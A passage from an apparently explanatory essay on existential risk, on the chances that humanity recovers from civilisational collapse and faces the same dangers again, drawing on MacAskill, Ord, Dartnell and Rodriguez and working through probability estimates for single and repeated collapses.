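*E* is the average wait for extinction and *R* the average wait for recovery. With an *E* of 870,000 years and an *R* of 10,000, the chance of recovery is 99%. With an *E* of 14,000, it falls to 58%. Her high figures therefore depend on the lowest of the three extinction rates and the assumption that recovery is always possible eventually. If there were a 10% chance that survivors could never rebuild, no estimate of this kind could exceed 90%.

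In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery from an extreme collapse at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels. These are personal judgements. Ord thinks recovery is likely but gives no figure in *The Precipice*, and Dartnell gives none in his interview.

### Facing the same dangers again

A rebuilt industrial civilisation could also make nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining enough technology that a civilisation could cause its own collapse.

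Survivors might decide never to rebuild the technology that had ruined them, but Rodriguez doubts that the decision would last, because every group would have to keep to it for thousands of years while machines offered obvious advantages to anyone who broke it. A ban on AI alone would be easier to keep than a ban on all industry, but people who knew of the disaster only as a legend might see no reason for either.

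Repeated collapses would make recovery less likely. If humanity had a 95% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have a 77% chance of recovering from five in a row, or 59% if the chance each time were 90%. The chance would probably also fall with each collapse, since Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild once or a few times but perhaps not many times.

By Ord's estimates, the years after industrial technology returned would be more dangerous than the long period without it. He puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly 1% over 10,000 years. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, given the technologies that people have now or may soon develop.
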